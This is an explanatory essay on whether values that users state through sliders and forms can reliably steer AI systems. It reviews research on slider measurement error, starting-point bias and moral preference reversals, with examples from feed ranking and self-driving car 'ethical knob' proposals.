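# How reliable are the values people state through sliders and forms, and can they steer an AI?

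## What a value setting is and what it assumes about the user

A value setting is an answer that a user gives through a slider, menu or form, and that an AI system stores as an instruction about how much weight to give a value such as tradition, tolerance or the user's own safety. Designers like these controls because people disagree about values, and a control lets each user decide instead of the company deciding for everyone. Psychologists and economists call any procedure for getting a person to express a preference or a value *elicitation*, and they have long studied how much the answer depends on the procedure. Whether an AI system should act on a value setting also depends heavily on how much the procedure affected the user's answer.

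### From tone of voice to moral weights

The controls that most people have met on a chatbot affect only its style. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in December 2025, amid complaints about the tone of a new model, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). Users can set four characteristics (Warm, Enthusiastic, Headers and lists, and Emojis) to More, Default or Less, according to OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. A user who turns warmth down and asks for help with a job interview should get advice as long and as complete as before, in a more neutral voice. A separate menu offers whole personalities, such as Professional, Quirky and Cynical, and OpenAI says that this choice, too, doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows.

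These settings control style rather than morals, though the line is slightly blurred because OpenAI says the Candid personality will point out risks and gaps, which affects content. Neither menu has an entry for loyalty, fairness or the interests of other people. A user who sets the warmth wrongly finds out from the next reply and can change it back.

The reasoning behind personalization applies to more than tone, though. OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* (2025) says that users can teach ChatGPT their preferences and that two people's versions may respond very differently by design. The user's choice is nearly reason enough for an emoji setting, but it has to justify much more when the setting controls how much weight a moral value gets.

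*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives users a slider for each of the 19 basic values distinguished by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz arranges these values in a circle, with values that share a motive next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Each slider runs from −1 (show less of this) to 1 (show more) in steps of 0.25. A language model rates every post in the user's own Twitter/X feed from 0 to 6 on each value. The system multiplies each rating by the slider weight for that value, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total. If a user sets tradition to 1 and personal security to 0.25, a post about security needs four times the rating to rank level with a post about tradition. A post rated 6 on caring gains 6 points if the user has set caring to 1, and loses 6 if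 the user has set it to −1.

The sliders changed the feeds drastically. The average rank correlation between the new order and the platform's own order was 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In blind comparisons, the 250 participants picked out the feed that followed their own sliders 63.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Those who had moved just one slider did so 72.6% of the time. This is decent evidence that the feed follows the sliders, but it doesn't show whether the sliders reflect the user's values.

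Similar weights now exist for the moral reasoning of language models. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) steer three older open models with two weights that add up to 1, one for utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total consequences, and one for deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. They describe the weights as user-specified, but in their experiments they set the weights themselves, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The experiments therefore tested how closely a model can follow a weight such as 0.7, but did not examine how a person would choose one.

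### The passenger's knob

In an older proposal, *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagined a self-driving car with a dial. Before setting off, the passenger uses it to choose how the car should behave when it cannot avoid harming somebody. The simplest version has three positions. In altruistic mode the car sacrifices its passengers to save other people, in egoistic mode it sacrifices other people to save its passengers, and in impartial mode it counts every life equally and minimizes deaths.

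Real accidents involve probabilities, so the proposal also has a continuous version. The position of the knob, *x*, is the weight of the passenger's life, and 1 − *x* is the weight of a third party's. For each course of action the car multiplies the weight of the person at risk by the probability that this person dies, and it takes the course with the smaller product. Suppose the passenger has chosen 0.6, which makes the passenger's life worth one and a half times a stranger's. Swerving would kill the passenger with probability 0.5, and going straight would kill a pedestrian with probability 0.9:

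- swerving: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- going straight: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, the second product would fall to 0.28 and the car would drive on, but with an impartial setting of 0.5 it would still swerve.

The same arithmetic shows how precisely the knob must be set. In the first case the decision flips when *x* passes 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64. A passenger who meant 0.6 could easily leave the knob at 0.65 without noticing. That would move the risk from one person to another, because the weighted risk of swerving would be 0.325 and that of going straight 0.315.

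Contissa and colleagues had legal reasons for giving the passenger this burden. A driver who kills to survive can often plead necessity. A programmer who decides in advance whom the car will kill could not make that plea in many cases, because the programmer is in no danger. The knob gives the choice to someone whose own life is at stake, so the defence may apply again. Contissa and colleagues would still allow for civil damages and for higher insurance premiums on egoistic settings. Their reasoning depends on the setting being the passenger's own moral choice, though they expect passengers to change it as circumstances change, for instance with a child on board.

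In a paper published online in 2016 and in print in 2017, Gogoll and Müller had already argued for the opposite policy, a mandatory setting for all cars that minimizes the risk of harm. Letting passengers choose freely creates a prisoner's dilemma. Each passenger does better with a car that protects its occupants, whatever the others choose, but when everyone chooses that way, everyone faces more danger than under the common rule. Contissa and colleagues, who discuss the paper, point out that a mandatory impartial setting might keep many people out of self-driving cars. In surveys from 2015, people approved of cars that minimize deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory settings and defends having none.

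Gogoll and Müller's objection would hold even if the knob captured every passenger's values perfectly. The knob might not be able to capture those values at all, and this separate doubt applies equally to a slider for tradition.

### Reliability and validity

A *stated preference* is what a person says they want or value. A *revealed preference* is what their choices, or their ratings of concrete options, imply they want. A value setting is a stated preference. Both halves of the survey result about cars are also stated preferences, because respondents described what they would want and had not bought or ridden in a car.

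The distinction matters to designers because the values people state can differ from those inferred from their behaviour. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention that a system could learn a user's weights from past behaviour, but they chose to ask users directly. Twitter/X ranks posts mainly by predicted clicks and other engagement, and the feeds it served were strongest in pleasure and novelty. When participants set the sliders themselves, posts expressing concern for others gained the most. This suggests a difference, but it is not a clean test of people's stated values against their own choices, because the platform's ranking also reflects the platform's interests.

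*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when the thing it measures has not changed. *Validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures what its makers want it to capture. Suppose a bathroom scale shows 73 kilograms every morning for a person who weighs 70. The scale is reliable but wrong, and repeating the measurement will not reveal the error. Another scale shows 66, then 74, then 70 for the same person. It is right on average, but any one reading can be off by as much as 4 kilograms, which matters here because a value setting is usually a single reading.

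Anyone can check a scale with a ten-kilogram weight, but researchers have no such reference for how much a person values tradition. They can only compare answers with other answers and with choices.

### The argument in six premises

A designer who reasons from "the user set this" to "the AI should act on it" relies on more than the words contain. Written out in full, the argument is this:

1. The control records the answer the user meant.
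2. Equivalent ways of asking would give the same answer.
3. Wording, order, options and defaults do not decide the answer.
4. The user would give the same answer next week.
5. The answer agrees with what the user chooses in particular cases.
6. There is a settled value behind the answer.

Therefore the AI should act on the setting.

Premises 2 and 4 concern reliability because they require the reading to stay stable across equivalent questions and over time. Premises 1, 5 and 6 concern validity because they connect the reading to what the user meant, to what the user does, and to something in the user that it measures. Premise 3 concerns both. Answers that shift whenever the wording shifts are unreliable, and if every user sees the same slanted wording, their answers may be consistent but all wrong in the same direction.

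None of the premises has to hold perfectly, and how well they must hold depends on what the setting controls. A warmth menu could violate several of them and do little harm, because the user reads the result and corrects it, whereas the passenger with the knob can't correct the result afterward. If a setting puts other people at risk, the six premises would not be enough, as Gogoll and Müller's argument shows. The designer would also have to show that the choice is the user's to make.

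Premise 1 can fail even when a user sets a slider carefully, because the user may not read the label as the designer does. In a first experiment with 141 people, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ranked feeds by one value at a time and asked participants which of two feeds showed more of it. For caring, participants chose correctly 89.7% of the time. For interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting or harming other people, they did no better than chance, at 47.1%, although only 17 people saw that value. The researchers suspect that some of Schwartz's concepts are harder to convey.

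The same project offers a direct but imperfect check of premise 2. The 47 participants who could move all 19 sliders had also filled in a 57-item questionnaire about the same 19 values. The researchers correlated each person's two sets of answers and found a positive correlation for 93.6% of them, with an average of 0.39. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as support for the idea that people set sliders to match their personal values. The positive correlation does support that idea, but it is modest. One set of answers accounts for about 15% of the variation in the other, so a feed built from the questionnaire could differ a good deal from one built from the sliders. However, the questionnaire and the sliders don't measure quite the same thing. As the researchers point out, somebody may value tradition in life but not want to read about it on Twitter/X. A system that stores only the slider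 position cannot distinguish that user from one who answered carelessly.

Premise 3 matters because someone also has to choose which sliders to offer and where they start. In the feed system, an untouched slider counts as zero, so a user who does not care about humility leaves the same record as one who never got that far down the list. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults who use social media, raises a related worry about the list. Its participants suggested value sliders as a way to control their feeds, but a ready-made set reflects the designers' idea of a good feed and could nudge users toward the designers' values and away from ones they would have named unprompted.

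The strongest challenge to premises 4 and 6 comes from *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024). Several earlier proposals for "artificial moral advisors", programs that help people make moral decisions, had the user specify moral principles and the program apply them. Giubilini and his colleagues object that such advisors treat a person's morality as static. Two of them, Giubilini and Savulescu, had proposed a similar advisor in 2018. They argue that letting users update their answers doesn't solve the problem, because the program still works from a fixed input while the user's values change. They would rather have a language model infer a person's changing values from their writing and behaviour, though they concede that nobody yet knows whether this is feasible.

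Their deeper point is that some values do not exist before the choices that express them. They describe an environmentalist who wants a small carbon footprint but is also devoted to family living far away, and who must decide whether to fly home. This person might set the sliders for nature and family both near the top, and may not know which matters more until the ticket has to be bought. Flying would go against one setting and follow the other, which already makes premise 5 hard to apply. If Giubilini and colleagues are right, premise 6 has a more serious problem, because the person would have had no ranking of nature and family before the choice. The flight would therefore not show that the sliders had recorded a ranking wrongly, and a better slider would not have found one.

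## Whether the control records the answer the user meant

Premise 1 requires the stored number to match the answer the user had in mind. To record that answer, the user works out what the scale's positions mean, moves a handle or cursor, stops somewhere, and confirms, sometimes just by closing the menu. Survey researchers call the gap between the ideal measurement and the answer they get *measurement error*. DeCastellarnau (2017), in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, drew on 88 publications and concluded that data quality did not depend on whether people picked an option, dragged a slider or typed a number. The effect of a slider's starting position was still unclear. Later experiments have found that both the input method and the starting position can matter, though usually not by much.

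Errors can enter at the first step if the user misreads the label, as participants in the feed experiments seem to have done with interpersonal conformity. The layout of the positions can also mislead people. Studies of moral judgment often use a scale between two options to find out whether people think the difference matters morally. In *Scale Effects in Moral Relevance Assessment*, Rybak found that people can express qualitatively different judgments depending on whether the scale has an odd or an even number of positions. An even number leaves no middle position for "no difference", and people seem to take the layout as a hint about what the question presupposes.

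The feed sliders, which run from −1 to 1, can be misread in a similar way. DeCastellarnau distinguishes bipolar scales, which run from one pole through a neutral middle to its opposite, from unipolar scales, which run from nothing to a maximum. Importance is naturally unipolar. A user who finds tradition unimportant might drag the handle all the way to the left, meaning "zero", and the system would subtract points from every post about tradition. Moving the handle more carefully would not prevent this error, and the stored −1 would look like a strong opinion.

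### Placing a known answer

The next steps are harder to study because when someone leaves a slider at 63, the researcher cannot tell whether the person meant 63, meant 60 and slipped, or had no particular number in mind. Angelike and Reips (2026), in *Measurement error is lower for visual analogue scales than for slider scales*, avoided this problem by asking 222 participants to mark a stated percentage on a line running from 0 to 100%. Participants had nothing to remember or weigh up, so the distance between the mark and the right answer comes from placing the mark. Some of that distance reflects the difficulty of judging by eye where 60% of a line lies, but this difficulty was the same for everybody, so the differences between the groups come from the controls.

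Each participant used one of five controls, assigned at random, to place each of 13 percentages from 5 to 95 twice. One group had a *visual analogue scale*, a line that is empty until the user clicks on it. Three groups had a slider with a thin handle, which started in the centre, at the left end or at the right end, depending on the group. The last group had the standard slider built into web browsers, whose larger handle starts in the centre. The researchers switched off clicking on the sliders, so the four slider groups had to drag the handle.

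| Control | People | Average error, in percentage points | Standard deviation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual analogue scale (click) | 45 | 2.72 | 0.89 |
| Slider, centre start | 38 | 3.35 | 1.80 |
| Slider, right start | 42 | 3.54 | 2.27 |
| Slider, left start | 48 | 3.80 | 1.72 |
| Standard browser slider | 49 | 3.88 | 1.99 |

The four sliders did not differ reliably from each other. Their average error was 3.66 points, 0.94 more than for clicking, which is a small difference on a 100-point scale. But slider users differed more from one another, and the same person's errors varied more from one percentage to the next, with an average standard deviation of 4.34 against 2.44 for clicking. Large errors are therefore more common with sliders.

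The errors remained even though participants could adjust each answer as often as they liked before pressing "Next". Participants also did not seem to notice that sliders were worse. On a scale from 1 to 7, slider users rated their own accuracy at 4.94 on average and those who clicked rated theirs at 5.04, a difference well within chance. A confirmation button only helps people correct the mistakes they notice.

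How much an error of this size matters depends on the system. On the feed sliders, neighbouring positions are 12.5% of the scale apart. If the handle snaps to the nearest position, a slip has to exceed 6.25% of the scale to change the stored number, and the average slip is well below that. The passenger's knob in the self-driving car has a much smaller margin for error. A passenger who meant 0.6 could reverse the car's decision by overshooting by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, only slightly more than the average slider error. The standard browser slider also did worst, compared with the other controls, at two values, one of which was 60%. Angelike and Reips suspect that its large handle, which starts in the centre, led people to drag too far out, past 40 on one side and past 60 on the other.

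These figures may not hold for a settings menu. Most sliders let the user click on the line as well as drag. Angelike and Reips did not test that kind, but they expect its error to fall between their two results. Also, only 23 participants used a phone, and their average error was 4.77 points, compared with 3.32 on computers. Fingers are wider than cursors, so the table may understate the error for phone users.

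### The pull of the starting point

A passenger who has already decided on 0.6 resembles the participants in that experiment. Many users will instead open a value setting without a number in mind and decide while using the slider. Brucks and Levav (2025), in *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments*, studied this situation in ten experiments with 22,722 people. They compared sliders with radio buttons, the small circles a user clicks to select one option.

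Earlier comparisons of sliders and buttons could not rule out the effect of the starting position, because a slider has one and a row of buttons usually doesn't. Brucks and Levav gave both controls a starting position. In their first experiment, participants chose a whole number from 1 to 8. Both the slider's handle and the selected button began on a 0 that did not count as an answer, so participants had to move off it to continue. Both groups saw the same options at the same distances, and the only important difference was that one group dragged and the other clicked.

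The 5,426 participants in this experiment answered questions on topics including their personality, their attitudes, what they would pay for things and what they thought was morally right. Slider answers averaged 4.75, compared with 4.95 for button answers. Slider answers were lower for every type of question, including moral judgments, though the difference for attitudes narrowly missed statistical significance. On the personality item "I am bossy", for example, slider users averaged 3.77 and button users 4.02, according to Stanford University's *Why clicks and movements matter in digital survey responses*.

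Brucks and Levav attribute the difference to attention. People using buttons read the options and decide before they click, but people using a slider start dragging while still deciding, passing 1, then 2, then 3. They attend briefly to each option as the handle crosses it, which makes them more likely to choose it. Because they stop at the first option that seems acceptable, their answers end up closer to the start.

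The other experiments tested this explanation against alternatives. When the handle started on the right, answers shifted to the right, so sliders don't simply make people give lower numbers. The effect also appeared with options that had no order or size, which suggests it isn't caused by people perceiving the distances between numbers differently on a slider. It disappeared when people clicked on the slider instead of dragging the handle, as expected if dragging is the cause. This happened both when participants chose how to use the slider and when the researchers told them. Slider users also touched the control sooner than button users, and eye-tracking showed them looking relatively more at the options near the handle's starting point. Some participants quickly dragged the handle straight to the far end. Brucks told Stanford University that these people knew at once that they wanted the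 end, so they had no reason to consider the options on the way.

This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but the effect is small, averaging 0.154 standard deviations across the experiments. A randomly chosen slider user would give an answer nearer the start than a randomly chosen button user about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the control made no difference. If one slider user in five stopped one position early, that would produce the 0.2-point gap found in the first experiment. The feed system would store 0.75 instead of 1 for a user who stopped one position early on tradition. A post about security, with its slider at 0.25, would then need three times the rating of a post about tradition to rank level with it, instead of four times.

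The experiments also can't show that the buttons were right. The two controls gave different answers, and there was no known correct answer to compare them with. Similarly, Thomas and Kyung (2018), in *Slider Scale or Text Box*, found in 11 experiments that the numbers people give on a slider can differ systematically from the ones they type. No third control exists that could show which numbers are closer to what people mean. Brucks says neither format is better in general, and that sliders might even help where people click the top rating out of habit.

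A more awkward problem for premise 1 is that some users may have no answer in mind before they touch the control. Brucks describes slider users as "forming their judgment as they drag". If that is right, it makes little sense to ask whether the control correctly recorded the answer those users meant.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

The two sets of experiments measured errors of about the same size. A gap of 0.2 points on a scale with seven steps is 2.9% of its length, and the average placement error was between 2.7 and 3.9%. They have very different consequences, though, because placement errors mostly scatter in both directions while dragging moves answers in one. A stored answer can be written as a sum:

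stored answer = intended answer + systematic shift + random error

*Random error* changes from one occasion to the next and is as likely to be positive as negative, while a *systematic shift* keeps the same direction every time. Suppose a user means 60, the control shifts answers down by 3, and the random error has a standard deviation of 4. One reading might be 52 or 61. If the user gives several independent readings, the standard deviation of their average is 4 divided by the square root of the number of readings, which is 2 after four readings and 1 after sixteen. But the average settles at 57 instead of 60, because averaging reduces the random error and leaves the systematic shift unchanged.

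Survey researchers can often tolerate random error because they average over thousands of people. A value setting usually comes from one answer by one person, so the stored number contains all of that answer's random error. Systematic shifts distort both survey averages and individual settings. They are also harder to detect, because a user who returns to the same slider next week will see the same starting point and may well give the same shifted answer.

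Placement errors can also be partly systematic. Participants in Angelike and Reips's experiment tended to place values between 10 and 50% too far to the left, especially 25 and 33%. The experiment found no reliable effect of the starting position, but this does not necessarily contradict Brucks and Levav, because participants were given the answer in advance and had little to decide while dragging. The main comparison also used the size of the errors and ignored their direction, so it could easily have missed a small shift to one side.

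### Ticks and numbers on the line

Where the user stops also depends on what the designer has drawn on the line. In *The Effect of Visual Appearance on the Performance of Continuous Sliders*, Matejka, Glueck and colleagues (2016) ran an online experiment that collected 250,000 answers from 2,000 people. In the main task, participants rated how black a grey square was by clicking on a line from white to black. The 50 greys were spaced at equal perceptual distances, so the answers should have spread smoothly along the line.

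When a slider had five tick marks, the middle one attracted more than 5.5 times as many answers as an even spread would have put there, even though the marks had no function and the pointer did not snap to them. Making the ticks very small and thin did not noticeably reduce this effect. Answers clustered slightly at the middle even on a line without ticks. When the slider instead displayed the current value as a moving number, answers gathered at round values such as 10, 50 and 75%.

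In a second task, participants had to find a stated percentage. The moving number gave the most precise answers of any design, though it was among the slowest. Ticks can also help with this kind of task. Angelike and Reips report that *Accuracy and precision of responses to visual analog scales* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2022) found that ticks reduce both the size and the spread of placement errors. So these aids improve the answers of users who have an exact number in mind but distort the answers of users who have only a rough sense of it. Someone deciding how much weight to give loyalty probably has only a rough sense. A stored 75 may then mean that the user had in mind a range from 65 to 85 and picked 75 because it was a convenient number.

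Much of this distortion cancels out over a large population, because a tick at 75 draws answers from both sides. It may not cancel out for an individual, since a user whose considered answer is near 70 could end up at 75 on every visit. Matejka and colleagues used clicks instead of dragging throughout, but their initial tests suggested that ordinary sliders behave the same way.

### The untouched handle

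At the last step, the system has to decide what counts as an answer. A click on an empty line shows that the user answered, but a handle still at its starting position could mean that the user chose that value or didn't answer. The untouched zeros in the feed system are ambiguous in this way, and so are product settings that nobody opens.

Counting untouched handles as answers produces too many answers at the starting point. Liu and Conrad (2019), in *Where Should I Start?*, varied the starting position in four web experiments with between 490 and 3,744 people. On scales with 101 points, significantly more answers were 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the handle started there. They concluded that these answers were unlikely to reflect what people really thought. On scales with 7 or 21 points, they found no consistent effect. Controls with few positions may therefore be less prone to this problem, but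 the experiments don't rule out the small pull that Brucks and Levav found with 8 options. Detecting an effect of that size reliably takes roughly 660 people in each group, and three of the four experiments had fewer than 1,000 people in all.

The alternative is to treat an untouched handle as a blank. Buskirk, Saunders and Michaud (2015), in *Are Sliders Too Slick for Surveys?*, did this in a survey of 3,598 people about their car insurance. The instructions told slider users to click on the handle if it was already at their answer, but many evidently didn't. When the handle started on the right, people left about 8 of 22 five-point questions blank on average. Blanks were about as common when it started in the middle, and the middle option was about 85% rarer among the recorded answers than with buttons or other starting positions. People who wanted the middle probably saw the handle already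 there and moved on.

These blanks changed the survey's results. The right end of the scale stood for satisfaction, and the groups whose handle started there reported lower overall satisfaction than the others, presumably because many satisfied customers left the handle in place and their answers weren't recorded. Treating untouched handles as blank therefore shifted the average away from the starting position. Counting them as answers also introduces a systematic error, but toward the starting position.

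In *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys*, Maineri, Bison and Luijkx (2021) also found that the starting position affected answers. They ran experiments in two surveys of students at the University of Trento, with 6,343 and 4,124 participants, and the effect appeared to be stronger on smartphones. They could not establish whether the cause was anchoring, in which a value that people see first draws their own estimate towards it. Showing numbers led to more rounding, as in the grey-square experiment, though less so on phones.

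### The case for sliders

Sliders do much better in a comparison with the ordinary questionnaire format. In *Slider versus Likert scales*, Vollbracht, Ottenstein and colleagues (2026) had 406 people report their feelings on their phones up to four times a day for three weeks. Half answered the questions about mood and negative emotions on a Likert scale (five numbered options), and half on a slider with 101 positions. The researchers assessed reliability by how well answers to several questions about the same feeling agreed with each other, and validity by how closely the answers followed participants' reports of stress.

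In the main analysis, neither format was significantly better on either count. By a second method, the sliders were somewhat more reliable for two of the three feelings. The slider answers also contained less random error, possibly because someone whose mood has changed slightly must either move a whole step on a five-point scale or give the same answer as before. Careless, self-contradictory answers were rare, though more common with sliders (2.1% of occasions, against 1.1% with the five-point scale). This evidence gives designers no general reason to avoid continuous scales.

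However, the result covers only some sliders. Vollbracht and colleagues left out starting positions and ticks because earlier studies had found that these distort answers, and they did not display the chosen number. Their control is therefore closer to the visual analogue scale of Angelike and Reips than to a settings slider whose handle starts at 50. The evidence on dragging on phones conflicts. Angelike and Reips cite an experiment with 28 students in which sliders did better than visual analogue scales, and one with over 1,000 people in which sliders did worse.

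Two controls can also be equally reliable when one of them systematically shifts answers, because adding the same amount to everyone's answers leaves every correlation unchanged. Vollbracht and colleagues compared the averages and found no significant difference for mood or for how clearly people understood their negative emotions. But on the slider, people rated their attention to those emotions 0.2 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. That shift is 5% of the scale, which is larger than the average shift from dragging, even though this slider had no starting handle.

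## Whether different ways of asking give the same answer

To learn how much a user cares about tradition, a designer could offer a slider, ask the user to pick between two posts, or ask how many posts about security the user would give up for one about tradition. Under Premise 2, the method shouldn't matter. Economists and psychologists call this requirement *procedure invariance*, which means that equivalent ways of asking must put the options in the same order. A *preference reversal* occurs when one way of asking puts A above B and an equivalent way puts B above A.

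Two ways of asking are equivalent if a person with consistent preferences would have to rank the options the same way in both. Someone who would rather have A than B should also demand more money for giving up A than for giving up B, since the options are the same in both questions. The numbers need not match, because a price in dollars and a rating out of ten use different scales. This requirement is fairly weak, and it may be too weak when the answers set a system's values. If a system multiplies posts' ratings by slider weights, for example, its results depend on how far apart the weights are as well as on their order.

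### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave the first clear demonstration that different ways of asking can give different answers. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, they used pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94.

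In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the riskier one, and 127 of the students did so every time. When they had chosen the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher in only 6% of cases.

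Lichtenstein and Slovic thought this happened because people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win, $16 or $4, and adjusting it downward for the chance of losing, usually not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds count for more. When a second group of students named the most they would pay for a bet, which keeps prices lower, the reversal rate fell to 51% and the opposite contradiction rose to 27%.

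Careless choosing could produce a similar pattern. If people had no real preference between the bets and picked at random, but reliably named higher prices for the riskier one, half of their choices would contradict their prices, nearly always in the predicted direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic had some evidence against this. Their students rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and those who chose the safer bet averaged 3.10 when their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 when their prices agreed with it. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money. They made each choice three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. Their prices still contradicted 56% of their choices of the safer bet. Chance may also play some part. Collins and James (2015) attribute such reversals to both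 the method of asking and random choice.

Economists had good reason to hope the effect was an artefact, because their theories assume that people have preferences that a method can discover. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that participants might behave oddly because psychologists ran the experiments. They tested for bargaining habits, allowed people to say they were indifferent, and paid some of them according to their answers. Participants who had chosen the safer bet reversed 56% of the time when their pay didn't depend on their answers and 70% of the time when it did.

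Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, describes market experiments that eventually eliminated preference reversals through repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A settings page has no such penalties and usually little repetition.

The same review shows why a reversal points to the method of asking. Call the safer bet S and the riskier one R, and call their prices P(S) and P(R). If a person's price for a bet is really worth the same to them as the bet, then somebody who reverses has these preferences:

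P(S) is as good as S, S is better than R, R is as good as P(R), and P(R) is more money than P(S).

Read from left to right, the chain implies that the person prefers P(S) to P(R), although P(R) is the larger sum. So either the person's preferences are circular, or the stated price was not worth the same as the bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested which was true in 1990 by also having people choose between the bets and sums of cash. Slovic reports that 10% of the reversals were circular and the other 90% were failures of procedure invariance. Nearly two-thirds of all the reversals came from people asking more for the risky bet than it was worth to them in a direct choice. Slovic points out that this doesn't make the choice the true preference, because the comparison only shows that price and choice disagree.

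The units people answer in seem to be part of the cause of these reversals. People who have to answer in dollars give extra weight to amounts already given in dollars. When the prizes were cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money, reversals dropped from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambling. When offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

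### Two prices for a life

Bets are a long way from moral values. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, used a problem that is much closer. About 600 people a year were dying on Israel's roads, and the transport ministry was considering two safety programmes:

| Programme | Expected deaths per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
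| Y | 570 | $12 million |

When participants chose between X and Y, 67% favoured X. Other participants did a *matching* task, in which they saw every number except the cost of X and filled in the cost that would make the two options equally good. A participant who wrote $40 million would consider X as good as Y at that price, and therefore worse than Y at its real price of $55 million. Only 4% of the matching answers implied that X was better.

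The two groups put very different prices on a life. Programme X saves 70 more people than Y and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 for each extra person saved. Anyone who chooses X is willing to pay at least that much. The participant who wrote $40 million would pay an extra $28 million for the same 70 people, or $400,000 each. A minister would conclude from the choices that most people value a life at more than $614,000, and from the matching answers that almost nobody does.

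Tversky and colleagues explained this by letting the weights depend on the task. Suppose a person judges a programme by the sum

value = *a* × lives saved − *b* × cost.

Only the ratio *a*/*b*, the amount of money the person would exchange for one life, affects which programme wins. Procedure invariance requires this ratio to be the same however the ministry asks. In the contingent weighting model, the ratio can change from task to task and tends to be higher in choice than in matching. This is the *prominence effect*, in which the more important of two attributes counts for more when people choose than when they match.

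A plausible reason is that people look for a justification when they choose, and "it saves more lives" is easier to defend than "it costs less". Slovic had found the same pattern in 1975 when he asked people to compare baseball players. Participants filled in the number of home runs that would make two players equally valuable to a team, and in a later session chose between the same two players. They mostly picked the one with the better batting average, which they considered the more important statistic.

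A simpler explanation may be that people filling in a missing cost start from the other programme's cost, $12 million, and don't move far enough from it, as the students did when they priced bets. That would produce low answers, and so a preference for the cheaper programme, even if people's weights never changed. Designers would face the same problem under either explanation, because the answer depends on which number the user has to supply.

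### Moral judgments

In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) tested whether moral judgments reverse in the same way. Across six studies with 719 people, they used sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which somebody kills one person to save others. Each pair of stories had one in which the killing is indirect, through some intervening mechanism, and saves 5 people, and one in which it is direct and horribly violent, and saves 100. A person who compares the two has to decide how much the extra lives saved make up for the greater violence.

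Some participants chose which act was more morally right, some rated each act, and some did a matching task. In the matching task, they might be asked how many people the violent killing must save to be as right as the indirect killing that saves 5. An answer of 30 implies that the violent killing is more right if it saves 100. The poster *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* gives the figures for several of these studies.

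Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, applied the method to medicine with 500 people across three studies. Participants judged which of two programmes for an invented cancer was more ethical to fund. One programme gave patients a better chance of survival, and the other spared them a painful or distressing symptom during treatment, such as mouth sores, migraine or depression. The table shows the average share of pairs in which people's answers favoured the programme that saved more lives.

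| Experiment | People | Matching | Choice | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landy and colleagues, separate groups | 97 | 0.92 | 0.60 | not used |
| Landy and colleagues, separate groups | 93 | 0.93 | not used | 0.53 |
| Landy and colleagues, same people twice | 134 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Lemli and Landy, separate groups | 149 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The third row is the most useful for judging a value setting, because it compares answers from the same people. Students came to the laboratory twice, about two weeks apart. All of them did the matching task in one session, and in the other they either chose or rated. The average was 0.86 in matching and 0.53 in the other two tasks combined, so at least about a third of the pairs changed sides. A drift in opinions between sessions can't easily explain this, because the researchers varied which task came first, and drift would have pushed the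 two orders in opposite directions. Lemli and Landy followed 138 students in the same way and found the same kind of reversal for the cancer programmes.

Choice and rating, by contrast, gave nearly the same averages. This is the strongest support for premise 2 in these experiments, but it is limited. Lemli and Landy tested whether the averages were equivalent and could rule out only a difference of more than 0.56 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Also, one group chose and another rated. Their averages could match even if many people would have answered differently on the other task, and a setting has to be right for the individual user who made it.

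Thinking styles predicted reversals only weakly. Students who said they trusted their intuition reversed somewhat more often, with a correlation of 0.24. That accounts for about 6% of the variation, too little for a designer to predict which users' answers will depend on the method.

People might read "more morally right" differently in different tasks, so Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues used more precise terms in *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?*. They asked 115 people how strongly they believed that each killing was forbidden, permissible or required, and the answers again reversed between matching and the other tasks. In a related experiment by Landy and colleagues, 100 people considered six dilemmas in which a direct killing saves 50 others. On average, those who answered yes or no called the killing right in 4.02 of the six dilemmas, while those who named the smallest number of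 lives that would make it right implied that 50 was enough in 5.55.

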